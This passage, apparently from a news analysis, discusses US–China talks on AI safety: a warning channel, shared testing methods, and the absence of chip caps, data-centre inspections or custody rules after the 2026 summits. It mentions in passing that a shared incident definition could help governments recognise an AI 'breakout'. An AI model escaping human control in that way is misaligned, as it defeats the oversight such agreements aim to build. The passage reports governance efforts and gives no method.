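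A warning channel and shared testing methods could become the first stage of a larger agreement. An agreed definition of a serious incident, for example, might later help governments recognise a breakout. But both governments can take these steps without giving up any chips. The new American export restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the reported outcomes of the 2026 summits include no cap on training, no inspection of data centres and no rule about where chips must be kept.

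The detailed plans for custody come from researchers and campaign groups. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the talks between Trump and Xi have produced nothing comparable for AI chips. The two are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.
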